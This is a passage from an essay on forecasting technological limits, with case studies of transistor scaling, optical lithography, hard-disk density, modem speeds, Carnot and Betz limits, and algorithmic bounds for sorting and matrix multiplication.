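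Craig Lent, an electrical engineer at the University of Notre Dame, similarly objected that quantum mechanics lets a designer shrink a two-well switch as far as desired by raising the barrier, and that chemists had already made molecular switches much smaller than 1.5 nm that worked at room temperature. Zhirnov and Cavin (2007), in *Comment on ‘Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata’*, defended their formula as a simple estimate of where tunnelling becomes significant. That is a reasonable defence of the number, but not of calling it a fundamental minimum, because one smaller working switch is enough to refute that claim.

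They also disagreed about heat. Zhirnov and Cavin argued that raising and lowering a barrier means moving charge through wires, which always have some resistance and so waste energy. Lent replied that these losses are like friction in an engine, which engineers can never eliminate but can keep reducing. The figure of 3.7 million watts assumes that each switch loses all its energy as heat, so it does not apply to the reversible circuits that Bennett's work made conceivable.

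The formula also contains the electron's mass. Inside a crystal, electrons respond to forces as if they had a different mass, which depends on the material. If this effective mass were a fifth of the free electron's mass, the minimum width would be 3.3 nm and the density would be five times lower. A heavier carrier, such as an atom, would allow a smaller switch.

It is less clear how much the limit depends on using charge to represent the bit. Markov suggests avoiding the limit by storing information in the spin of electrons, the polarisation of light or magnetic flux. Zhirnov and Cavin think such carriers obey the same physics and have similar limits, and Lent agrees with them on this point.

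Finally, the density is for one flat layer of switches. A second layer would double the number per square centimetre of chip, but the heat from both layers would have to escape.

A density of 5 × 10^13 per square centimetre is therefore a rough guide, not an exact bound. It is more credible because a different argument, which does not use the electron's mass or the height of a barrier, gives a similar figure. According to Markov, atomic spacing limits even radical devices to one per nanometre, which would be 10^14 per square centimetre in a flat layer.

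### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

Heat became a constraint long before transistors came anywhere near these sizes. Until the early 2000s, chipmakers had avoided the problem by following a recipe named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. They divided every length in a transistor by some factor s, and divided the voltage by s too. The effects follow from the energy of one switching operation, which is proportional to the capacitance (the charge stored per volt) times the square of the voltage:

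- The capacitance falls by s and the voltage squared by s², so the energy per operation falls by s³.
- The transistor can switch s times as fast, so its power falls by s².
- A given area holds s² times as many transistors, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips was faster and denser without running hotter. But this required the voltage to keep falling, and at room temperature, lowering the voltage at which a transistor turns on by 60 millivolts increases its leakage up to tenfold. When engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the transistor's lengths, the energy per operation fell only in proportion to those lengths. Doubling the density and raising the speed as before would then have doubled the heat per unit of area.

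Designers gave up the extra speed. According to Gargini's *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023), Intel's Prescott processor reached the practical power limit of 115 to 130 watts in 2003. A year later, Markov reports, Intel cancelled a processor meant to run at 4 gigahertz (4 billion clock cycles a second) because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry's roadmap had forecast 10 gigahertz for a later generation of chips, but those chips ran at 3 to 4. In 2020, IEEE forecast that clock speeds would fall from 3.5 gigahertz in 2025 to 2.9 in 2034 because thinner wires slow signals down.

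Transistor density kept rising. From 2005, chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, and later to build accelerators, which are circuits specialised for one kind of task. Gargini, who chairs the roadmap, writes that this returned performance growth to near its historical rate, although many tasks do not divide neatly between cores.

When Dennard scaling ended, physics stopped a long exponential trend within a few years. Voltage could no longer fall, so power per unit of area became the limit. The size of atoms had little to do with it, and the Landauer bound of kT ln 2 had even less. By Ho and colleagues' figures, switching a logic gate in present chips takes at least 10^-16 joules, or about 35,000 times that bound. A forecaster who treated "Moore's law" as a single trend in 2003 would have been wrong about either speed or density, because shrinking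 transistors had improved both and only speed stopped improving.

### Why "2 nm" is not a length

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or node, after a length. In 1994 the industry defined that length as half the pitch (the spacing from one line to the next) of the tightest layer on the chip, usually a layer of wires. Gargini complains that companies have since chosen whatever definitions suited them. He puts the most advanced processes of 2023 at about 12 nm by the 1994 definition, with 10 nm due in 2025, although the industry was already talking about 3 nm and 2 nm nodes.

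The real dimensions below come from *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, Samavedam's slides from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing processes with the major chipmakers. "A14" and "A10" stand for 14 and 10 ångströms, or 1.4 and 1 nm.

| Node name | Gate pitch | Tightest metal pitch | Half the metal pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 42–45 nm | 20–22 nm | 10–11 nm |
| A14 | 40–44 nm | 17–19 nm | 8.5–9.5 nm |
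| A10 | 38–42 nm | 15–17 nm | 7.5–8.5 nm |

No dimension in this table is close to 2 nm. Between the "2 nm" and A10 nodes, the name halves, but the gate pitch falls by less than a tenth. If the names were lengths, halving them would quadruple the density. According to Wccftech, imec's plans extend to nodes below "0.2 nm" in 2046, which as a length would be less than the distance between neighboring silicon atoms.

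Forecasts can go wrong when they treat node names as physical lengths. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, will stop improving. It assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nm, roughly the size of a silicon atom. It uses the node name to approximate transistor size because the two were correlated in the past. On this basis, it forecasts that performance will plateau between 2027 and 2035.

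In 2026 IBM announced a "0.7 nm" process. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* gives its density as 666 million transistors per square millimetre, or one per 1,500 square nanometres, a square about 39 nm wide. The number in the name has reached Epoch AI's atomic limit, but the transistors are still tens of nanometres apart. The size of an atom therefore doesn't support the forecast, though its date may turn out to be right for other reasons.

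### Production and roadmaps in 2026

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass production of its "2 nm" process in late 2025, and Samsung started its own the same year, according to *State of Moore's Law 2025* (2025). Both use gate-all-around transistors. TSMC's process offers 10 to 15 per cent more speed than its "3 nm" predecessor, or 25 to 30 per cent less power.

Forecasts of when transistors will stop shrinking sideways have moved several times. An early white paper for IEEE's roadmap, described in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, put the end at about 2024. The roadmap's 2020 edition expected the main dimensions to level off around 2028, with no further sideways shrinking possible after 2031, and the 2022 edition kept the 2028 date. The white paper and the 2020 edition give the same reason, which is that the channel would stop shrinking at about 12 nm, with no room left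 for the contacts. These dates depend on both the limit and an assumption about how fast the industry is approaching it, so slower progress postpones the date even if the limit stays the same.

In imec's 2026 roadmap, the gate pitch has almost stopped shrinking. Tom's Hardware reports that it stays at 42 nm, the low end of the range for today's "2 nm" chips, from the A10 node through A5. Further gains in density will have to come from using the space better and from stacking.

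Better use of the space mainly means shorter standard cells, the small blocks of a few transistors from which designers assemble a chip. Engineers measure a cell's height by the number of metal wires, or tracks, that fit across it. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* gives six tracks for the "2 nm" node and 5.5 for A10. Multiplying these by the middle of each range for track spacing in Samavedam's table gives a cell height of about 126 nm at "2 nm" and 88 nm at A10. The area per gate falls by about 36 per cent, although the gates are still nearly as far apart.

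Every CMOS circuit needs two complementary types of transistor, which today lie side by side. A complementary FET, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other, which Intel found can shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50 per cent. Imec expects the industry to adopt CFETs in the early 2030s, starting with the A7 node. Intel showed stacked transistors at a gate pitch of 60 nm in 2023, and TSMC built a working stacked circuit at 48 nm a year later. IBM's "0.7 nm" process uses a version of the same idea.

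Stacking avoids the limit set by a flat layer but makes heat harder to remove. IEEE calculated in 2020 that if designers kept power per unit of area constant, stacked chips would have to run at an average of only 0.8 gigahertz by 2034. Designers would again give up speed for density, much as Zhirnov and colleagues predicted.

### About 200-fold left in energy efficiency

If heat is the tighter constraint, the energy per operation may matter more than the size of a transistor. Ho and colleagues, working at the research group Epoch AI, estimated how low it could go in conventional CMOS processors. They added up two costs:

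energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre of wire × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²)

For each quantity, they chose a range of plausible best values. Each switch takes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, since a reliable bit needs an energy barrier much higher than kT ln 2. An operation on 4-bit numbers involves between 30 and 3,000 switches, and the voltage is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. The wires use 36 times as much energy at the highest voltage as at the lowest.

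They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

The estimate of a 207-fold improvement has a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years from 2023, and improvements of 40-fold to 1,000-fold would take 14 to 27 years.

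This estimate is much tighter than the Landauer bound because it assumes much more about the device, including digital logic, bits stored as electric charge, memory separate from the processor, and circuits that discard their energy at every step. Its central value corresponds to about 74,000 times kT ln 2 for each 4-bit operation. Some of the ranges also come from existing chips and industry roadmaps rather than laws of nature. The estimate is best read as an engineering limit on a broad family of designs, set partly by physics.

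### Density, cost and total computation

The size of atoms limits the number of switches in a given area of one layer. The rate at which the world's chips can calculate depends on several other factors as well:

operations per second = switches per area of one layer × number of layers × total area of silicon × operations per second from each switch

Chipmakers can add layers, make larger chips or make more chips. They can also get more arithmetic from transistors of the same size. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that third is about ten times as many as a bare multiplying circuit needs.

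Cost does not follow density closely either. The cost of a transistor levelled off around 2012 while density kept rising, so denser chips do not guarantee cheaper computation. Computation can also become cheaper after density stops rising, because factories can become cheaper to run and designs more efficient.

Energy comes closest to setting a ceiling on computation per dollar. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the hardware became free and electricity stayed at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, their central estimate would allow about 10^22 16-bit operations per dollar, roughly 2,000 times what an H100 delivers per dollar over five years at full speed. Cheaper electricity or reversible circuits would raise this ceiling without requiring smaller transistors.

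## Predicted technical limits that failed, and limits that held

The estimate that processors could become about 200 times as energy-efficient combines physical law with judgements about what engineers will be able to build. Experts have made such estimates for decades, and some are now old enough to check. The most closely studied concern optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon.

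### The limit on optical lithography in 1977

To print one layer of a chip, a machine called an aligner shines light through a mask, a template of the circuit pattern. A lens projects the image onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. The manufacturer strips away the exposed resist and uses the rest as a stencil for the next step.

Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, an effect called diffraction, so a lens blurs any detail much finer than the wavelength. The finest feature that an aligner can print is given by

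resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the illumination angle and how well the manufacturer controls the process. A smaller result means finer features.

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), Rebecca Henderson tried to explain why this technology was still in use after so many predictions that it would be replaced. She collected the research costs and sales of every aligner that companies had developed from 1962, when work on the first commercial product began, to 1986. She also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer on each project where she could, and sent them her draft histories to correct.

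Experts first predicted the limit with confidence in 1977. They took k1 to be about 1 and thought that the numerical aperture could not go much above 0.167. Aligners at the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, which gives 0.436 ÷ 0.167, or about 2.6 micrometres. The experts doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be practical, so they put the final limit at 0.240 ÷ 0.167, or 1.44 micrometres. (Henderson calls 240 nanometres the "i-line". That name belongs to a line in the spectrum of mercury at 365 nanometres, which on the same assumptions would have given 2.2 micrometres.)

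X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths than the light used in optical lithography, and the industry expected one of them to replace it. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

### How the assumptions gave way

The figure of 0.167 came partly from a second formula. A wafer has to lie within a certain distance of the plane where the image is sharp, and this depth of focus is

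depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)².

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, as a margin of error. With k1 = 1, this means that

0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)² = 3 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The wavelength cancels, leaving a numerical aperture of 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. The leading aligners of the late 1970s also focused light with mirrors, whose numerical aperture was very hard to raise above that value. Lens-making seemed a mature science, so few people expected better lenses to help.

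Each of these assumptions failed during the 1980s. Aligners with glass lenses, which allow a larger aperture, appeared in 1978 and were widely accepted within a few years. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, then entered the industry, and their Western rivals needed years to catch up with their lens designs. Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the resolution, a ratio of 1:1 instead of 3:1. With that ratio, the same calculation allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k1 to about 0.8 in production and to 0.5 or less in research.

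The table below gives the formula's results for these values. The last two rows use figures from Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* and show what production machines achieved.

| Assumptions or machines | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | k1 | Resolution (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, light then in use | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,600 |
| 1977, shortest practical wavelength | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
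| Larger lenses | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| Larger lenses and research-grade resists | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Production, about 1990 | 365 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 510 |
| Production, 2010 | 193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 39 |

By the early 1990s the accepted limit was about 0.2 micrometres, a seventh of the 1977 figure. Industry experts told Henderson that the wavelength of light made this limit unavoidable. At the rate chips were shrinking, this meant optical lithography would stay at the leading edge for only three or four more years, but that forecast also failed.

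The rival technologies had to print ever smaller features to compete. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. X-ray masks were also harder to produce accurately because they had to be the same size as the printed pattern, while optical masks were typically five times its size.

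Henderson points out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have used the resolution formula to explain the end of optical lithography. The 1977 forecast would then have looked like a deduction from physics, although it depended just as much on guesses about lenses and customers.

### From one exposure to several, and then to a new source

One part of the formula does have a floor. The finest pattern that a lens can project comes from two beams that reach the wafer from opposite edges of the lens. Where they cross, they form stripes, and the distance from one stripe to the next is the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture. Engineers quote half that distance, the half-pitch, which is

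0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

Therefore, k1 cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer, which is 1 for air.

At a lithography conference in 2001, Dennis Buss of the chipmaker Texas Instruments used this floor to calculate a limit of 70 nanometres for 193-nanometre light, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry's problems, solutions exposed at lithography's annual showcase* (2001). His figure implies an aperture of about 0.7, which was normal for lenses of the time.

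Lens improvements raised the numerical aperture to about 0.9, and engineers then replaced the air with water. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at this wavelength, so the aperture could rise above 1. Brueck (2004), in *Optical litho*, calculated that this "immersion" method would lower the limit to 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.3, or about 37 nanometres. Rothschild reports that immersion machines were printing at 38 nanometres in production by 2010. Their k1 was 0.27, so close to the minimum of 0.25 that a single exposure could gain almost nothing more.

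Chipmakers then used more than one exposure. The floor applies to the distance between neighbouring lines, and Brueck explains that overexposing the resist can make each line thinner without bringing the lines closer together. A manufacturer can print every second line this way, store the pattern in a temporary layer, and print the remaining lines in the gaps. A related technique uses only one exposure, with extra steps to deposit and etch material, and has printed patterns with an effective k1 of 0.15. Brueck expected double exposure to cost two or three times as much as single exposure, and the two patterns must line up to within about a nanometre.

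Markov reports that manufacturers eventually used 193-nanometre light for chips of the "14 nm" generation, and comments that "some limits are formulated to be broken". The law of diffraction held in every exposure, but the predicted limit also relied on the assumption that each layer of a chip gets only one exposure, which turned out to be wrong.

Around 2019 chipmakers began volume production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines focus it with mirrors. With a numerical aperture of 0.33, the same formula gives a lower limit of about 10 nanometres for a single exposure.

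Extreme ultraviolet took far longer to introduce than its supporters expected. At the 2001 conference, Paolo Gargini of Intel said that the key opportunity for it would come in 2003, and a panel of specialists foresaw no technical obstacle that would stop it. Two other proposed successors were never adopted. Engineers worked on 157-nanometre light from 1997 to 2003, then abandoned it largely because of problems with the lens crystals. They also looked for immersion liquids with a higher refractive index than water, but the transparent ones offered too small a gain. Rothschild concludes that extrapolating from the latest success is also an unreliable way to forecast.

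Optical lithography lasted partly because of cost. *Limits of Lithography* (2001) reports that improving optical equipment a little further had always been cheaper than replacing it. Nobody could have deduced when that would change from the physics of both methods alone.

### Thermal stability in hard disks

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains, a few hundred of them in the disks of the 1990s. To reverse its magnetisation, a grain must cross an energy barrier proportional to its volume. Heat occasionally carries it across, with a probability that follows the same exponential as for electrons in a transistor. On the common assumption that a grain makes a billion attempts a second, it keeps its magnetisation for about seven years on average if the barrier is 40 kT, and for half a second if it is 20 kT.

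Halving every length on a disk quadruples the number of bits per unit of area, but cuts the volume of each grain, and so its energy barrier, to an eighth. The disk's ability to keep data therefore drops sharply once the grains shrink below a certain size. According to an article in Semiconductor Digest, engineers thought a barrier of 55 kT was necessary to keep data for more than five years.

Charap, Lu and He (1997) simulated this process in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities* and projected an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch. Their bound applied to longitudinal recording, in which the magnetisation lies along the surface of the disk. They also assumed a limit on how strongly the material could resist reversal, because the write heads then available could not magnetise material that resisted more strongly.

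In *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), the IBM researchers Thompson and Best listed three earlier predictions of the maximum recording density, at 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and called such attempts "dismal failures". The best disks by then stored nearly a hundred times as much per square inch as the highest of the three. Thompson and Best considered the thermal limit more fundamental, because the earlier figures had come from perceived engineering limits. But they named several ways to postpone it, such as squarer bits, materials whose magnetization is harder to reverse, and better error correction, and they expected these to take longitudinal recording to 100 to 200 gigabits per square inch.

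A research consortium confirmed the problem, according to IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*, and longitudinal disks went on to reach about 100 gigabits per square inch. Manufacturers then switched to perpendicular recording, in which the magnetisation points into or out of the disk. This allows a stronger field from the write head and a thicker magnetic layer, so each grain can have more volume without taking up more area. Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* puts the limit of perpendicular recording near 1,200 gigabits per square inch, which disks had almost reached by 2023.

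The next method uses a material that the head cannot write at room temperature. A laser heats a tiny spot for less than a nanosecond, the head writes the bit, and the spot cools. heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+* reports that Seagate now ships such drives with 4 terabytes per disk. In March 2026, Trantham's *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* showed laboratory results at 7 terabytes per disk, but listed the loss of magnetic strength in very small grains among the obstacles to higher capacity.

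Charap's figure was too low by a factor of about three as a limit on longitudinal recording, and by a factor of at least 33 as a limit on hard disks. Using it to forecast disk capacity required assuming that disks would keep using longitudinal recording, and this was the weakest part of the argument. Researchers had experimented with perpendicular recording since the early years of magnetic storage, and RCA engineers had filed a patent on writing with heat in 1954.

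Thompson and Best correctly predicted that the thermal limit would slow the growth of density rather than stop it. Density had grown by about 40 per cent a year for decades, but the Computer History Museum reports that growth has been below 10 per cent a year since about 2010. A forecaster who dismissed the limit because the three earlier ones had failed would have missed the slowdown.

### Shannon's limit and the telephone modem

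A modem sends digital data over a telephone line as sound-like signals. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a channel with random noise can carry, almost without errors, at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies it transmits, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. This is a theorem, so no invention can beat it on a channel that fits the description.

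Pelkey (2016), in *Interview of G. David “Dave” Forney, Jr*, records a story about an early misuse of such theorems. In the 1960s, a founder of the small company Codex told a general that it was developing a modem for 9,600 bits per second. The general replied that somebody at Bell Labs had proved to him that 2,400 was the absolute limit. Forney, an engineer at Codex, heard this second-hand, so the details may be wrong.

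If the general remembered correctly, the proof can't have been a sound application of Shannon's formula. With a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz, a capacity of 2,400 bits per second would mean an S/N of 0.74, so the noise would be louder than the voice. The mistake may have been to confuse signals with bits. Later modems sent only 2,400 signals per second, but they chose each one from a larger set. A signal chosen from 16 possibilities carries four bits, which gives 9,600 bits per second, and one chosen from 64 carries six, which gives 14,400. Codex introduced a modem for 19,200 bits per second in 1985.

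By the mid-1990s modems were close to Shannon's limit. *The Truth About High-Speed Modems* (Beckman, 1995) gave about 28,000 bits per second as the fastest practical speed, based on a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1,000 for most American lines. *An Equalizer Design Technique for the PCM Modem* (Ayanoglu, Dagdeviren and colleagues, 1998) put the limit for conventional modems at about 36,000. Shannon's formula gives almost exactly that for a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4,000. The best conventional modems reached 33,600 on very good lines.

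Soon afterwards, manufacturers sold modems rated at 56,000 bits per second. These used a channel that the usual calculation did not describe. On a good line, most of what engineers had treated as random noise was rounding error from the telephone exchange, which measured the incoming signal 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of about 256 levels. By the 1990s, internet providers had digital connections to the telephone network, so their equipment could send the exact levels that the exchange used, and nothing needed rounding on the way to the customer.

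Without the rounding errors, the limit became the number of independent measurements per second times eight bits. Ayanoglu and colleagues calculate a limit of 48,000 to 64,000 bits per second, depending on the bandwidth. DSL later carried millions of bits per second over the same copper wires by using frequencies far above the range of a voice call, which increased the bandwidth.

Shannon's theorem was correct throughout, and modems connecting two ordinary telephone lines came within about 7 per cent of the limit calculated from it. A forecaster could have relied on the theorem to predict the speed of those connections. Predicting the speed of home internet access also required assuming that both ends of the connection would stay analogue.

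### Carnot and Betz

In some cases engineers have spent a century or more approaching a limit without passing it. A heat engine takes in heat Q₁ at a high temperature T₁, turns part of it into work and gives off the remainder, Q₂, at a lower temperature T₂. Its hot source loses entropy of Q₁/T₁ and its surroundings gain Q₂/T₂. Under the second law the gain must be at least as large as the loss, so Q₂ is at least Q₁T₂/T₁. The share of the heat that becomes work is then at most

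1 − T₂/T₁.

Sadi Carnot found in 1824 that the maximum share of heat an engine can convert into work depends only on the temperatures between which it operates. For steam at 600 °C and surroundings at 25 °C, the maximum is 66 per cent. The best steam power stations convert just under 50 per cent.

Engineers have nevertheless raised the efficiency of power stations far beyond what Carnot's contemporaries could have expected, by running engines hotter. Burning gas enters the most advanced turbines at about 1,600 °C, where the Carnot limit is 84 per cent. Power stations that combine such a turbine with a steam engine reach about 64 per cent. A forecast based on the hottest boiler of Carnot's day would have been too low, although his formula has always held. The formula does not apply to devices that do not run on heat, such as fuel cells, which turn chemical energy directly into electricity.

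The Betz limit, which the German physicist Albert Betz published in 1920, concerns wind turbines. A turbine takes energy from the wind by slowing it down. If it slowed the air to a standstill, no more air could pass through, and if it did not slow the air at all, it would collect nothing. Suppose that the wind leaves at a fraction x of its original speed. The air passes the blades at the average of the two speeds, and the share of the wind's energy that the turbine captures is

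½(1 + x)(1 − x²).

This has a maximum of 16/27, or 59.3 per cent, when x = 1/3. Good modern turbines reach 45 to 50 per cent, so Betz's limit is fairly tight. A funnel around the blades can raise the output of a given rotor, but it does so by collecting wind from a larger area.

The Betz limit caps the share of the wind's energy that a turbine can capture, but it barely constrains how much electricity wind power can produce or at what price. Manufacturers have increased the output of a single turbine many times over by building larger rotors on taller towers, even though they had hardly any room left to improve that share.

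### Ten-gigahertz processors

Forecasters have also expected too much. Around 2001 the chip industry widely assumed that processor clock speeds would keep rising as they had in the 1990s. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* reproduces a list in which Intel promised 10-gigahertz processors by 2005. *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reports that in August 2001 an Intel executive showed a 3.5-gigahertz prototype and said the same design should eventually reach 10 gigahertz.

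The industry's joint roadmap of 2001 also projected clock speeds of 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016, according to a table reproduced in slides by Kahng (2002). Processors of the 2010 generation ran at only 3 to 4 gigahertz because, once Dennard scaling had ended, faster chips ran too hot.

Pat Gelsinger, a senior engineer at Intel, had warned of the relevant limit, "fundamental power limitations", in a 2001 paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*. Yet in April 2002, as the company's chief technology officer, he predicted 30 gigahertz for 2010, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* lists among failed predictions. Markov explains that forecasters counted on solutions long before anyone had developed or tested them. He gives a similar example from quantum computing, a 2004 roadmap that forecast machines with 50 quantum bits by 2012.

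In 2001, the chip industry's experts underestimated how finely 193-nanometre light could print circuits and overestimated how fast the resulting transistors would run.

### Why nobody knows the failure rate

Brueck writes of optical lithography that its end "has often been forecast, and the seers have always been wrong". He was arguing for the technology, but the history up to 2004 supports him. The cases people study are not a random sample of predicted limits, so they don't show that such limits nearly always fail. Henderson studied lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, and Thompson and Best collected three bad predictions to show how hard prediction was.

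A limit that holds rarely makes as good a story as one that is passed. In the 2001 conference talk where he predicted the 70-nanometre limit, Buss also said that within five years the industry would have to abandon silicon dioxide, the material that had always insulated the gate of a transistor, because the layer was becoming too thin. He was nearly right, as Intel replaced most of the silicon dioxide with a hafnium compound in 2007. His failed prediction is easy to include in a history of lithography, but the successful one is seldom mentioned as a limit that held, perhaps because chips kept improving anyway.

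An unbiased count would need a list of predictions, including the dull ones, drawn up before anyone knew the results. No such count seems to exist, and even a complete list would be difficult to score. Rothschild quotes an expert who wrote in 2002 that optical lithography would need a successor for the "45 nm" generation, "Without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". Immersion was arguably such an invention, so the prediction could count as correct, although Rothschild presents it as an example of how poorly people foresee the technology's development. Charap's bound is also difficult to score, because it was wrong by a factor of three or of more than thirty, depending on what it was supposed to limit.

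Without a count of predicted limits, we can't say whether they usually fail or usually hold, but individual cases suggest which part of a prediction tends to fail. The predicted limits that failed in lithography, disks and modems all assumed some feature of the equipment or practice of the time, such as the size of a lens, the direction of magnetisation or an analogue connection. These cases are few and selected, but there is also a logical reason for the pattern, because engineers can change equipment but not physical laws such as those governing diffraction.

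### Henderson's conclusion and a reply to it

Henderson concludes that predicting a technology's limits from the internal logic of the product "is likely to be fundamentally misleading". The limits of optical lithography also depended on its components, on what its users needed and could do, and on related technologies such as resists. People in the industry had worked with the same design for so long that they mistook its present performance for an absolute limit. She adds that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because companies stop investing in a technology they expect to become obsolete.

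Her evidence comes from a single industry, so it shows that confident experts can make this mistake and not how often they do. It also leaves room for a more favourable view of physics. The resolution formula gave the right answer every time, provided that someone put in the right numbers. An analyst in 1977 could have asked which of those numbers came from physics. The 0.167 depended on mirrors and on a margin that customers preferred, and the value of 1 for k1 summed up current resists and working methods. Physics itself required only that k1 be at least 0.25 in a single exposure and that the aperture be at most 1 in air. At 240 nanometres, these values give

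0.25 × 240 ÷ 1 = 60 nanometres.

The analyst could then have reported that light of this wavelength, in air and with one exposure, would never print a half-pitch below 60 nanometres. That statement would still be true today, and it includes the conditions that engineers later changed by using shorter wavelengths, water and repeated exposures.

Henderson would probably accept much of this, since she recommends both analysing the physics and being willing to question what everybody in the industry assumes. Her interviews suggest that questioning the assumptions is harder. The specialists did not think of 0.167 as an assumption, and it is much easier to see that it was one now that lenses have passed it.

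The safer answer is also less useful for setting dates. The two figures for 1977, 1,440 and 60 nanometres, differ by a factor of 24. Rothschild gives the industry's usual pace as a 1.43-fold reduction every three years, and at that rate going from the larger figure to the smaller takes about 27 years.

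## Limits on algorithms: theorems and unproved conjectures

The 60-nanometre figure still holds because diffraction limits every lens. An algorithm, the sequence of steps that a program follows, is not a physical object, and a programmer can replace it without changing the machine that runs it. Limits on algorithms therefore have to come from mathematics.

For limits on algorithms, a proof replaces the law of nature, and a definition of the task and the allowed operations replaces the description of the device. The forecaster still needs a linking premise to get from a number of operations to a price or to a model's abilities. A proof is more certain than any physical law because no experiment can overturn it, but it covers only the operations in the definition, and programmers can use others.

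### Sorting

Suppose that a program has to put n names into alphabetical order, and that it can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Counting gives the minimum number of comparisons:

1. The names can arrive in n! different orders, where n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Each order needs a different rearrangement, so the program has to tell them all apart.
2. A comparison has two possible results, so h comparisons can produce at most 2^h different sequences of results.
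3. If 2^h is smaller than n!, at least two of the orders produce the same sequence. The program then rearranges both in the same way, and at least one of them comes out wrong.
4. Therefore h must be at least log₂(n!), which for large n is about n log₂ n − 1.44n.

Sorting a million names takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s that sorts each half of the list separately and then merges the halves, never uses more than about 18.95 million. No comparison-based method can therefore improve on merge sort's worst case by more than about 3 per cent.

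Radix sort needs no comparisons. Given the million numbers from 000000 to 999999 in random order, the program deals them into ten piles by their last digit, stacks the piles in order, and repeats this for each remaining digit from right to left. Numbers that land in the same pile keep their order from earlier deals, so the list is sorted after six deals, or six million placements.

The theorem does not cover this method, because dealing a number into one of ten piles has ten possible results instead of two. Repeating the count with ten results per step gives a new minimum of about 5.6 million placements, and radix sort comes close to that too. With a thousand piles, two deals would be enough. The method needs extra memory for the piles, and it works only on items that consist of digits or letters. Someone who ranks wines by tasting them in pairs still needs n log₂ n − 1.44n tastings.

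Double exposure got chipmakers past the floor on optical lithography in much the same way.

### Multiplying matrices

Most of the arithmetic in training a model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries. Each entry combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second and takes n multiplications, so the obvious method needs n³ in total.

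In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it requires more additions. A program can apply the method to a large n-by-n matrix by cutting it into four blocks, treating each block as a single entry, and repeating the method within each block multiplication. Every doubling of n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81.

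The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives most of the upper bounds below.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Rows times columns | 3 | 8-fold |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7-fold |
| Best methods before September 2026 | 2.371 | 5.2-fold |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 2.258 | 4.8-fold |
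| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8-fold |
| Writing down the answer | 2 | 4-fold |

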